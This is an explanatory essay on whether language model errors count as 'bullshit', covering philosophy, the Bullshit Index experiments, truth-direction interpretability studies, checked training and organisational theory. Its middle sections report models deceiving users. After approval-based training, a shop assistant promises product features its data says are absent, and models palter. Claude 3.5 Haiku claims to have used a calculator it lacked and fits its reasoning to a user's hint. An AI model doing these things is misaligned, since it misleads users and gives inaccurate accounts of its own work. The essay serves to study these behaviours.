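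Routledge also argues that a model can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and later tuning.

A language model is least reliable on subjects people have written little about, such as hearing loss in bell-ringers. A compass becomes useless near the magnetic pole, but elsewhere navigators have charts showing how far off it is, whereas a language model's users have no such charts.

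Routledge draws on two philosophical theories for his account of function. Larry Wright (1973) holds, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas (2010) connect an artefact's function to a plan for using it, which designers typically work out and pass on to users.

Both theories cast doubt on the claim that a language model's function is to be convincing. On Wright's theory, a trained network has its present form because of everything that training rewarded, which can include predicting text, pleasing raters and solving problems correctly, so its function is mixed. On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, the intended uses matter, and companies offer chatbots for search, research and customer service, where people want true answers. An invented reference is then a malfunction, which is close to what "hallucination" suggests.

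A product can perform its function badly, and its makers may know this. If a company sells a chatbot as a research assistant without caring whether it is reliable enough for research, the sales pitch is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, whether or not the chatbot's answers are.

Sariyar (2026) proposes another function in *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Sariyar argues that models are useful because they approximate "what is expected to be expected", which lets a conversation continue without reference to truth or intention. This describes well how a model fills in a reference list, since anyone can tell from the list's form what should come next. Sariyar offers the account as an alternative to calling the output bullshit, but Hicks and colleagues could accept nearly all of it, because by soft bullshit they mean text that meets expectations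 without reference to truth.

The accounts disagree most clearly about particular answers. The table gives the verdicts that follow from each of them.

| Account | Invented reference, written from memory | Real reference, written from memory | Bixonimania, repeated from a retrieved page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks and colleagues | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Fisher | Bullshit | Bullshit, if nothing checked it | Not bullshit |
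| Wyatt | Bullshit | Not bullshit, if it helps the reader | Bullshit, if the reader wants medical facts |
| Routledge | Not bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |

### What depends on the word

Hicks and colleagues think that the choice of word affects how people predict errors, which remedies they try and whom they blame. Hicks also told Times Higher Education that he hoped the term "bullshit" might dissuade students from using the technology.

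In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) holds that whether it is a good idea to call bullshit on a program depends on the case. People who do so should understand how the program works and what it produces, and be able to recognise bullshit. This standard is reasonable, but understanding the program is hard when developers keep changing how they train their models. Someone who learned how ChatGPT worked in 2023 may be wrong about the chatbot they are using now.

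Hicks and colleagues object that "hallucination" suggests an unusual event, although the same process produces a model's true and false sentences. This is broadly correct, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent to truth. A cheap thermometer also produces its right and wrong readings by the same process, and its readings still depend on the temperature. The model's process also isn't the same in every respect, since wrong answers are more likely than right ones to change from one run to the next. Farquhar and colleagues use this difference to detect wrong answers.

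If language models bullshit, we should expect their false answers to sound as confident as their true ones and to be common wherever a made-up detail looks as plausible as a real one. Invented references fit this well. But the word "bullshit" can mislead people about how much they can learn from the answers. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) compares two friends who each say they slept three hours. The listener can infer that one slept longer, because he is a known liar who always understates his sleep, but can infer nothing from the other, who is bullshitting.

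That may be true of the friend, but it isn't true of a model that is usually right. Even Hicks and colleagues accept that a speaker indifferent to the truth can be more accurate than chance. If a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 95 percent of the time, its answer to such a question is good evidence, whether or not the model cares about the truth. The strength of that evidence depends on the model's accuracy on that kind of question, which the user may not know.

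Hicks and colleagues argue that calling errors hallucinations encourages people to try to fix them by improving a model's inputs, for example by connecting it to a database. They report that this had worked poorly. With Wolfram Alpha, ChatGPT improved only moderately at simple mathematics and still often failed when a question took several steps. Later tools have worked better, such as Rao and colleagues' tool for testing web addresses, and an engineer can build such a tool without first settling what to call the errors. Changing what training rewards can also help, and calling the errors bullshit might even encourage this, since the term places the fault in what developers built the model to do.

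Landes accepts the label and recommends using language models only for what users can check themselves. A programmer can run the code a model writes, and a reader can think through a moral argument. This is sound advice for the doctor, who can look up the three articles in a few minutes. It works less well for a long report, because checking every sentence may take as long as writing the report.

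The argument about blame is the least certain. Hicks and colleagues worry that "hallucination" lets companies blame the model for faulty output. But a fault in a product usually counts against the manufacturer. Calling a brake failure a malfunction doesn't excuse the company that made the brakes. Calling the output "bullshit" could even help the company, because a user who relies on a well-known bullshit machine seems careless. Hicks and colleagues give no evidence of how either word affects whom people hold responsible.

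People who call the output bullshit also disagree about who the bullshitter is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. It contrasts this with Carl Bergstrom's view that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, so the bullshit has to be defined by the designers' intent. Hicks and colleagues identify the user as the bullshitter, at least in the case of the student essay.

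Asking what each person knew and could have checked helps to assign blame. A company that knows its chatbot invents references and still advertises it for literature searches is to blame for that, even if its engineers care about accuracy. A doctor who passes the list along without looking anything up is to blame for a different failure, which *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* describes, in Frankfurt's words, as repeating something "quite mindlessly". Institutions can share the blame. *The Polite Liar* (2025) reports Sparrow and Flenady's argument that universities that adopt AI writing tools risk reproducing an institutional indifference to truth. A funder that requires three references and never reads them was already indifferent to their accuracy before anyone used a chatbot.

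## Do models keep track of what is true?

If a language model is indifferent to truth, its claims should not depend on what it takes to be true. Researchers have tested this by comparing what models claim with what they appear to believe. Others have looked inside the network for signs that it distinguishes true statements from false ones.

### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang of Princeton University and colleagues, makes the comparison with a number called the Bullshit Index. For each statement, the team needs the model's belief $p$ and its claim $y$. To get the belief, they put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of the answer that affirms the statement. The claim is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The index is

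$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief in statements the model claimed were true, $\mu_0$ is the average belief in those it claimed were false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claimed were true. The quantity $r$ is the usual correlation, adapted to the case where one variable is a yes or a no.

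An index near 1 means that the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the beliefs or systematically contradict them. Both an honest model, with an $r$ near 1, and a model that systematically says the opposite of what it believes, with an $r$ near −1, score near 0 because the formula ignores the sign of $r$. This matches Frankfurt's view that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, has to keep track of the truth.

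Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant whether each of four phones supports 5G, and the assistant believes that they do with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Claims about the four phones | $r$ | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined |

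An assistant that says yes to everything is the most obvious bullshitter in the table, but the formula can't give it a score because there are no denials to average. In a real test, a few stray denials usually make it possible to calculate a score.

The index also doesn't measure how confident a claim sounds. If the assistant flatly says yes whenever its belief is 0.6 and no whenever it is 0.4, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0, although about four in ten of its claims will be wrong if its beliefs are well calibrated. *The Polite Liar* calls this the calibration trap. A model can give a date for the first steam engine without qualification while its internal probability is only 60 percent, and standard measures of calibration will not detect the mismatch.

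### What training on approval did

The team's main experiment used Marketplace, a set of 1,200 scenarios in a simulated online shop. The customer sees three products and their prices, while the assistant also has a table of their features. For the cheapest product, the table listed the feature the customer wanted as present, listed it as absent, or had no entry for it. The researchers ran the resulting 3,600 scenarios on two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

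The table gives the share of scenarios in which Llama-3-8b told the customer that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table contained | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665. On a separate 0-to-1 measure of how closely the claims followed the facts in the table, the score fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. Customers gave more than 80 percent of responses the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase.

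The team also counted four types of bullshit, adapted from a book by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West. They used three test sets: Marketplace, prompts on political topics, and a new benchmark called BullshitEval. BullshitEval has 100 assistant roles, such as a financial adviser or a car salesperson, each with four versions of the background facts and six standard questions, which makes 2,400 scenarios. The last three columns show how much each type increased after RLHF, in percent.

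| Type | Meaning | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Flowery language without substance | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead, such as citing a fund's past returns but not its risks | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say" | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
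| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

Every figure went up, but the increases were several times larger in the shop. A regression on customers' purchases there suggests that paltering also became more harmful. A response that paltered lowered the customer's benefit by 0.49 points on the team's scale before RLHF and by 0.89 points afterwards, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same.

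These counts are less reliable than the Marketplace table because a language model, o3-mini, decided which types each response contained. It agreed with the majority of human judges 70 to 90 percent of the time, but the humans hardly agreed with each other, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Weasel words are especially hard to judge. They appeared in 91 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of questions about conspiracy theories, and in 36 to 83 percent of answers on political opinions, depending on the model. Some of those hedges may have been evasive, but "it could be argued" is also a fair way to describe a position on a disputed question.

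As a remedy, the team recommends on its project page that raters give feedback only once they have seen a simulation of what happens to the customer after the purchase. Raters then stop rewarding promises that turn out to be false.

### Written-out reasoning and divided loyalties

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers did not make it more truthful. On BullshitEval, it increased GPT-4o-mini's empty rhetoric by 20.9 percent and its paltering by 11.5 percent. Unverified claims rose by 16.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

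The researchers also wrote prompts with a conflict of interest, in which the assistant had to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own commercial aims. With these prompts, unverified claims rose by 26.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other three types generally increased too.

Neither change moved the Bullshit Index significantly. It was already 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, so it had little room to rise, as the researchers acknowledge. (The correlations printed beside these values are ten times too large for the formula, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.) The two high values are also hard to interpret because the researchers kept only scenarios with unfavourable background facts for this test, such as a fund with high risks. A well-informed model should have roughly the same belief in all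 of them, and a correlation can't show much when one of its two variables barely varies. A completely honest model would admit the problem every time, so its answers wouldn't vary either and its score would be undefined.

The researchers also prompted models for much of the bullshit they then counted. One prompt told GPT-4o-mini that it was a salesperson trying to sell a used car with engine misfires. The model admitted the misfires but recommended the car to "anyone in need of a reliable ride at a reasonable price". That is bullshit by almost any definition, but it is also the sales talk that the role calls for. The example shows how readily a model will supply expected text, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same model does when a user just wants to know something.

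### Indifference or deliberate misstatement?

The Marketplace results mix two kinds of falsehood. When the assistant had no information about a feature and promised it anyway, it was bluffing, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit. When its table listed the feature as missing and it still promised the feature, it contradicted information it had just received, which we would call lying if a person did it. After RLHF, Llama-3-8b promised the feature in most cases of both kinds.

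The index can't separate bullshit from lies because it describes a pattern over many statements. Suppose a salesman knows his stock but answers yes to every question. A high score seems right because his policy ignores the facts, but customers who bought the wrong phone heard a falsehood from someone who knew better. It is reasonable to call the policy bullshit and the particular statement a lie. The trained model's answers still depended partly on the facts. It promised the feature in 97.8 percent of cases when the product had it and 67.9 percent when it did not, a difference of about 30 percentage points.

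It is also debatable whether $p$ measures a belief. $p$ is the model's answer to the same question in another format, and models often respond differently when the wording changes. Strictly, the index measures how closely two kinds of output match. This matters less in the shop, where the researchers knew what was in the assistant's table and could check its claims against the table directly.

A more recent experiment tested whether models reason for different lengths when they lie and when they are indifferent to the truth. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter who ignores whether an answer is true. The researchers expected the liar to reason longest, because it has to work out the truth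 and then avoid it, and the bullshitter to reason least, because it doesn't need the truth.

Contrary to the expectation about the bullshitter, truthful answers took less reasoning than either lies or bullshit in all three models. Apparently a model needs extra reasoning to disregard the truth on request, which would be odd if it always disregarded the truth. But Morales and colleagues studied role-play, and the models may have used some of the extra text to work out how to play the part. The experiment provides little evidence about models that produce falsehoods without instructions.

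### Reading truth from the network

As a model processes text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers feed in statements they know to be true or false, record the hidden states, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. If they find one, they can use it to classify new statements as true or false from their hidden states alone.

Such directions exist in many models. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), earlier studies also found that pushing the hidden state along such a direction can steer a model towards true or false completions. This matters because a signal that an outside observer can read may have no effect on the words the model chooses.

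The same paper offers an explanation for the signal. By the time a model has read "The capital city of France is", it has retrieved something like "Paris" from what it memorised in training. If the next word is "Rome", the text conflicts with the retrieved answer. The researchers trained small networks on artificial data and found that, once a network had learned to look up facts, further training made it separate true statements from false ones internally, without needing a built-in notion of truth.

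If that is how it works in large models, the signal measures agreement with what the model memorised. For most facts, such as the capitals of countries, this matches the truth because most of what the training text repeats is right. But in a model that had memorised the bixonimania papers, the signal might well mark "blue light causes bixonimania" as true.

The signal is also inconsistent, and it is weakest where a user would most want a warning. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that not all models have a consistent truth direction. More capable models have stronger ones, especially for statements containing "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when the model has to compute something to reach the answer. They also change with the layer and with whether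 the prompt asks the model to assess correctness. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that, in small models, a single direction captures less of the available signal the more facts the model is unable to produce.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested whether a model's hidden states contain information that its answers don't show. They used 50 questions with known answers to compute the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, then used that difference to choose among the options in new multiple-choice questions. On a science test, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy was 44.4 percent when they took the model's most probable option and 66.5 percent when they used the hidden states. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, five small models scored between 28.7 and 39.5 percent with the most probable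 option and between 72.1 and 81.2 percent with the hidden states.

A gap of this size would mean that the models internally represent many truths that don't show up in their answers. But the direction learned from the science test did not work on TruthfulQA, and in two of three models the directions for different tests were almost unrelated. With fifty examples from one test, the method may be learning what correct answers in that test tend to look like. When used to detect wrong answers to single questions, it scored 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probabilities, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The paper also appears under the title "Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not", which suggests that the team has become more sceptical.

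### Names that a model recognises

A related signal indicates whether the model has enough information to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a simplified copy of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to guess how the model reaches an answer, then tested the guess by turning features up or down in the real model.

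When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replies that it can't find a record of him. The features behind this reply, which the researchers label "can't answer", are active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

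The same mechanism can explain an invented citation. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It replied that it couldn't name a paper when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known answers, even though the model could not supply a correct one. When the team suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. The doctor's third reference on bell-ringers, which credits a real audiologist with a non-existent article, may have a similar origin.

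So this model did have a mechanism that kept it from making things up, but it responded to familiarity, and a familiar name doesn't guarantee a correct fact. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes another case, in which a small open model confidently connected the Eiffel Tower with Dubai in Arabic.

Lindsey and colleagues also apply Frankfurt's term to some of Claude's reasoning. They gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. Claude gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no trace of a calculation and call this bullshitting. In another version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers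 changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. But when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it did compute it, using the root of 64, and a false hint did not change the result.

The same network calculated in one case and made up a number in the other, and a reader could not have told from the replies which was which. This makes it hard to give one verdict on everything a model writes. The evidence is limited, because the method gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They also can't rule out a calculation that their tools missed, and some of their interventions had to be very strong to have any effect.

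### Training against checked answers

Some of these findings make sense in terms of what training rewards. Suppose that a right answer earns approval with probability $a_r$ and a wrong answer with probability $a_w$. If the model is right with probability $P$, its expected reward is

$$P\,a_r + (1-P)\,a_w = a_w + P\,(a_r - a_w)$$

Being right more often increases the model's reward only to the extent that $a_r$ exceeds $a_w$. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the difference is zero and training doesn't reward accuracy. Raters do notice some errors, so *The Polite Liar* goes too far when it describes RLHF in general as a system in which truth "carries no gradient". The difference can also be negative, as when a customer prefers a false promise to a disappointing truth.

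For some problems, developers can replace the rater with a program. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, and for computer code it runs a set of tests. Then $a_r$ is 1, $a_w$ is 0, and a convincing wrong answer earns nothing. (Like an exam without penalties, a reward this simple gives the model no reason to admit ignorance.)

But the program usually checks only the final answer. If the user's hint in the cosine problem had been correct, working backwards from it would have earned the same reward as an honest calculation. Code that passes the tests may still fail on inputs they don't cover. The model learns to satisfy the check, which is the same as being right only if the check is good enough.

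### A proof that had to be true

Mathematics has the strictest checks. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called a kernel verifies each one. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge published only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, not a conventional paper with the argument.

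A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It had to meet four conditions:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. Mathematicians had written it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and experts had vetted it.
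2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, by different programmers in different languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

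The third condition is easy to overlook, but a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem with the same name would pass the other three. The communities also ran the checkers on an exported copy with no executable code, in case the original files could interfere with the checking.

A plausible but invalid step, the mathematical equivalent of an invented reference, would have stopped the proof no matter how fluently it was written. Mathematicians have begun to wait for formal checks like this one before they announce results. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster published three results on the equations of fluid flow in September but held back a fourth because its verification in Lean had not finished.

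Accepting the certificate doesn't require trusting Claude. Landes makes a similar point. He imagines a speaker who remarks on the village in Monet's haystack paintings and later admits that the remark was bullshit. A listener who has meanwhile looked at the paintings and seen that the remark was right loses nothing when the speaker admits this. The comparison isn't perfect, because nobody has read the 17 million lines. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true because they trust the checkers, and in their statement the communities look forward to work that will explain the new ideas in the proof.

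### A concern for truth, or a function that tracks it?

A checker can make the final product reliable even if the system that wrote it is not. If a model proposed a thousand invalid proofs and one valid one, the checker would accept only the valid one. The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude cares about truth, though it does show considerable skill at finding it, because filtering arbitrary text would not produce a valid proof of that length. In formal mathematics, at least, the best models are far from Frankfurt's picture of someone who says whatever suits the occasion.

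Caring about truth normally means letting the facts limit what one says, even when nobody checks and a falsehood would be welcome. By that standard, most of the evidence suggests that models do not care about truth. After training on approval, the shop assistant usually promised the feature even though it had the facts in front of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku made up the value of a cosine it could not compute, and adjusted its reasoning to suit the user. These models were small or old, so current ones may do better.

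"Indifferent" doesn't fit well either, since Llama-3-8b's claims followed the facts fairly closely before RLHF, and Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default. A more accurate description is that these models have several mechanisms that respond to truth, or to something near it, and that other mechanisms can override them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar view about understanding. It finds that models learn factual connections and track changes in the world, but that they run several mechanisms in parallel in a way unlike human thought. It recommends giving up the yes-or-no question of whether models understand.

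Researchers don't yet know whether training a model on answers that a program can check also makes it more accurate on other questions. To find out, they could train one copy of a model on approval and another on checked mathematics and code, then test both in the simulated shop, where no program grades the answers. If the second copy reported missing features more often than the first, instead of promising them just as readily, the training would have improved accuracy beyond checkable subjects.

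## Why do institutions expect text that nobody checks?

Since long before chatbots existed, schools, companies and governments have asked people for reports, plans and statements without intending to find out whether they are true. Most institutions are less strict about text than mathematicians, who can check every line of a proof and don't count it as one until someone has.

### The obligation to speak

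In 2018 John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, tested a version of Frankfurt's remark that people can't avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they don't understand. Nearly 600 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, read that a man named Jim had pulled out of a race for the city council, and Petrocelli invited them to list five possible reasons (Jarrett, 2018, *The results are in from the first study*).

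Petrocelli varied what the participants knew about Jim, how obliged they were to give reasons, and who would read their answers. Half the participants first read 13 facts about Jim, such as that he liked to be admired. Half saw a notice saying they didn't have to give any reasons. Half were told that the judges scoring their answers knew Jim extremely well. Afterwards, the participants rated how much they had cared about evidence and established knowledge when they wrote their reasons. The instructions never mentioned bullshit, because Petrocelli doubted that people would admit to it.

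People reported less concern for evidence when they had no facts about Jim, when they felt obliged to answer and when the judges were not experts on him. Knowledgeable judges discouraged bullshitting when participants were free to say nothing, but when participants felt they had to answer, those who knew nothing about Jim bullshitted a lot even for judges who knew him well. Petrocelli concluded that the obligation to give an opinion seems to matter more than the chance of getting away with bullshitting (quoted in Poynter, 2018).

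One of these results was almost guaranteed, because participants who knew nothing about Jim had no evidence to consider and could not honestly give a high rating. Petrocelli had also asked for possible reasons, which invited them to guess, and on most philosophers' accounts a guess is not bullshit if everyone understands that it is a guess. The effect of the notice is more informative because the notice didn't change what anyone knew. But some people may have skipped the question because of it, and those who still answered may have had more to say.

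Smithsonian magazine's *Study Looks at Why We All Spew So Much BS* describes a second experiment, in which 234 psychology students explained their opinions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some heard nothing about a reader. The others expected a sociology professor with expertise in these subjects to assess what they wrote. Petrocelli told some of this group that the professor agreed with them, others that the professor disagreed, and the rest nothing about the professor's views. Students who expected the professor to disagree admitted to the least bullshitting. Those who expected the professor to agree admitted to more, as did those who heard nothing about a reader.

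So an expert reader was not enough to make students careful if the expert was on their side. Many institutional texts have this kind of reader, such as a manager who commissioned a report and wants it approved. But all these measurements are self-ratings, and a student who expects a hostile professor may feel more careful without being so. Schley (2018) also points out in *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?* that Petrocelli didn't account for the participants' cognitive abilities.

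### Text that makes an organisation look legitimate

Unlike Petrocelli's participants, who had to satisfy a reader, people in organisations often write because a rule requires it, and nobody may ever read the text. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) set out to explain why organisations have so many plans, departments and procedures that bear little relation to their daily work.

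Meyer and Rowan argue that an organisation needs the confidence of outsiders as well as results. Investors, regulators and job applicants expect a well-run organisation to have a personnel office, a safety programme and a set of forecasts. These make it look responsible, whether or not they improve the work. An organisation without them looks negligent and may face lawsuits or higher insurance premiums. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations myths because people take the value of such things for granted, but they don't mean that the things are useless.

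This explains why a text can be valuable even if it has no readers. Meyer and Rowan observe that economic forecasts help to justify a company's plans to investors, "though no one may read, understand, or believe them." If the plan fails, managers can point to the forecast to show that they were prudent. For both purposes, the forecast has to look professional but doesn't have to be right.

General rules often don't fit particular jobs. A government curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in front of the teacher. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations usually respond by "decoupling", which means keeping the official structure while letting staff get on with the work informally, and avoiding inspections that would reveal the gap. The alternatives have drawbacks. An organisation that ignored the rules would lose support, and one that openly admitted that its procedures don't match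 its work would damage its legitimacy. Promising reform would amount to saying that its present structure is wrong.

For example, a hospital's board might adopt the mission statement "We provide excellent, compassionate care to every patient." Funders and applicants expect a hospital to have a mission statement and would notice if it were missing. The statement is vague because it has to suit surgeons, nurses and accountants. Approving it doesn't change how the wards run, because no duty roster or treatment depends on it.

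To test the sentence, someone would have to decide what "excellent" means and compare, say, the hospital's infection rates with those of other hospitals. The hospital has little reason to do this, because outsiders already assume its care is good and a bad result would put its failure on record. Outsiders often don't check either. Meyer and Rowan say accrediting agencies, trustees and governments tend to accept an organisation's credentials and vague goals at face value, because this is more stable than relying on inspection.

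The same hospital will check a chart of drug doses carefully, because a wrong dose can kill a patient and a pharmacist can spot the error. Meyer and Rowan similarly note that customers and governments can inspect each car a factory makes, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate is defective. Their theory therefore predicts that unchecked text will be most common where results are hard to judge, as in schools, research departments and public administration.

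Meyer and Rowan argue, without accusing anyone of fraud, that an organisation that can't inspect everything depends on people assuming that their colleagues act in good faith. They add that public displays of commitment may encourage people to do their best. For example, the hospital's nurses may try harder because of the sentence on the wall.

The paper illustrates its theory with examples and proposes tests, such as whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include economic projections, but it reports no results. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) challenges a standard assumption of the theory that grew out of the paper, that policymakers who promote such practices believe in them. If some policymakers don't, a rule that demands a report may itself be text that its author doesn't expect anyone to take seriously.

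### How empty talk becomes normal

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organisation wants certain texts, but not how its members learn to write and tolerate them. Spicer (2020), in *Playing the Bullshit Game*, treats bullshitting as a social practice that people take up to belong to a group, get things done and feel good about themselves. He defines bullshit as empty and misleading communication. This definition is broader than Frankfurt's because the speaker may believe what they are saying.

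Spicer names three conditions that encourage the practice:

- Conceptual entrepreneurs are people with ready-made ideas to sell, such as consultants, leadership speakers and some academics. They keep an organisation supplied with phrases.
- Noisy ignorance is a lack of knowledge combined with pressure to speak. Middle managers often know little about their subordinates' work but have to say something as the boss. British ministers face the same problem when they take over an unfamiliar department.
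- Permissive uncertainty is a situation in which nobody knows what will happen and almost any claim to knowledge is acceptable. Spicer's example is artificial intelligence before chatbots. An analysis of 2,830 European "AI start-ups" in 2019 found that about 40 percent did not use the technology at all.

Institutions can become permissive because people let a colleague's weak claims pass and expect the same leniency for their own. Spicer compares this to a factory where the manager overlooks petty theft in return for obedience. Checking everything would also take time and start arguments. Two departments can therefore approve each other's strategy papers for years, even if neither believes them.

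Drawing on work by McCarthy and colleagues (2020), Spicer describes four ways listeners respond to empty claims. They may let the claims pass in silence, or join in and add some of their own. They may also believe the claims, which is often a sign that they are newcomers. In a study of hitch-hikers that Spicer cites, only the inexperienced took the older travellers' stories for the truth. Or listeners may object. Only this response brings the conversation back to whether the claim is true, but it is the hardest, because refuting a claim usually takes far more effort than making it and can damage a relationship.

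*Bullshit and Organization Studies* (Christensen, Kärreman and Rasche, 2019) gives further reasons why people don't challenge bullshit. Listeners may not care about the subject, or they may like the speaker. Some enjoy feeling that they alone have seen through it. Others can't tell whether their colleagues have noticed, so everyone can recognise the bullshit and still say nothing.

Christensen and colleagues' own employer, Copenhagen Business School, used to display the slogan "where University means Business." They report that most of the faculty members they spoke to seemed to view it cynically. Faculty rarely if ever used the slogan, and when someone mentioned it they typically smiled and changed the subject. It stayed on the buildings anyway, since nobody had much to gain by objecting.

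Spicer argues that successful bullshitting spreads. It starts as improvised talk in a small group, turns into a routine and then enters templates and official reports. A vague claim looks more solid once it becomes a ranking or a box to tick. Bullshitting can also backfire. In one study he cites, a company's share price suffered when its chief executive used more management jargon in calls about a merger. But companies have also raised their market value by adding ".com" or a reference to blockchain to their names.

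The theory fits both results too easily, because it predicts that people will bullshit more when this improves their image and less when it harms it, which is true of most behaviour. Predicting what will happen in a given company requires knowing in advance which audiences will be impressed. Petrocelli's second experiment suggests that the audience's knowledge matters, since the students were most careful when they expected a knowledgeable opponent. Analysts on a merger call fit that description better than an investor who buys shares because of a fashionable name.

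### Can empty text be useful?

Christensen and colleagues argue that vague text is useful to managers, though they don't defend bullshit. Managers have to direct people who dislike taking orders. Phrases about shared goals let them do this without giving a direct command, so everyone saves face. A strategy also describes the future, so it would be uninspiring if managers limited it to established facts.

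Some of these statements may help bring about what they describe. Christensen and colleagues call this aspirational talk. The brewer Carlsberg, for example, announced a strategy to reduce irresponsible drinking to zero. Nobody could know that this was achievable, and a sceptic might well call it bullshit. But once the company published the goal, employees and campaigners could quote it when the company fell short.

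This defence depends on somebody comparing the goal with the company's conduct, because otherwise the text can't be used to hold anyone to account. Meyer and Rowan's theory gives a reason to doubt that anyone will, because both the organisation and the outsiders it depends on tend to avoid such comparisons.

Empty language does the most harm when people use it to make decisions that depend on facts. A hospital mission statement that nobody believes does little harm, because surgeons don't consult it before operating. NASA's staff, however, used empty phrases when they discussed whether hardware was safe. Christensen and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Vaughan found that routine talk of "acceptable risk" and a "can-do attitude" had changed how people at NASA assessed danger, and that this familiar language conveyed danger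 poorly. She rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules.

### Bullshit jobs

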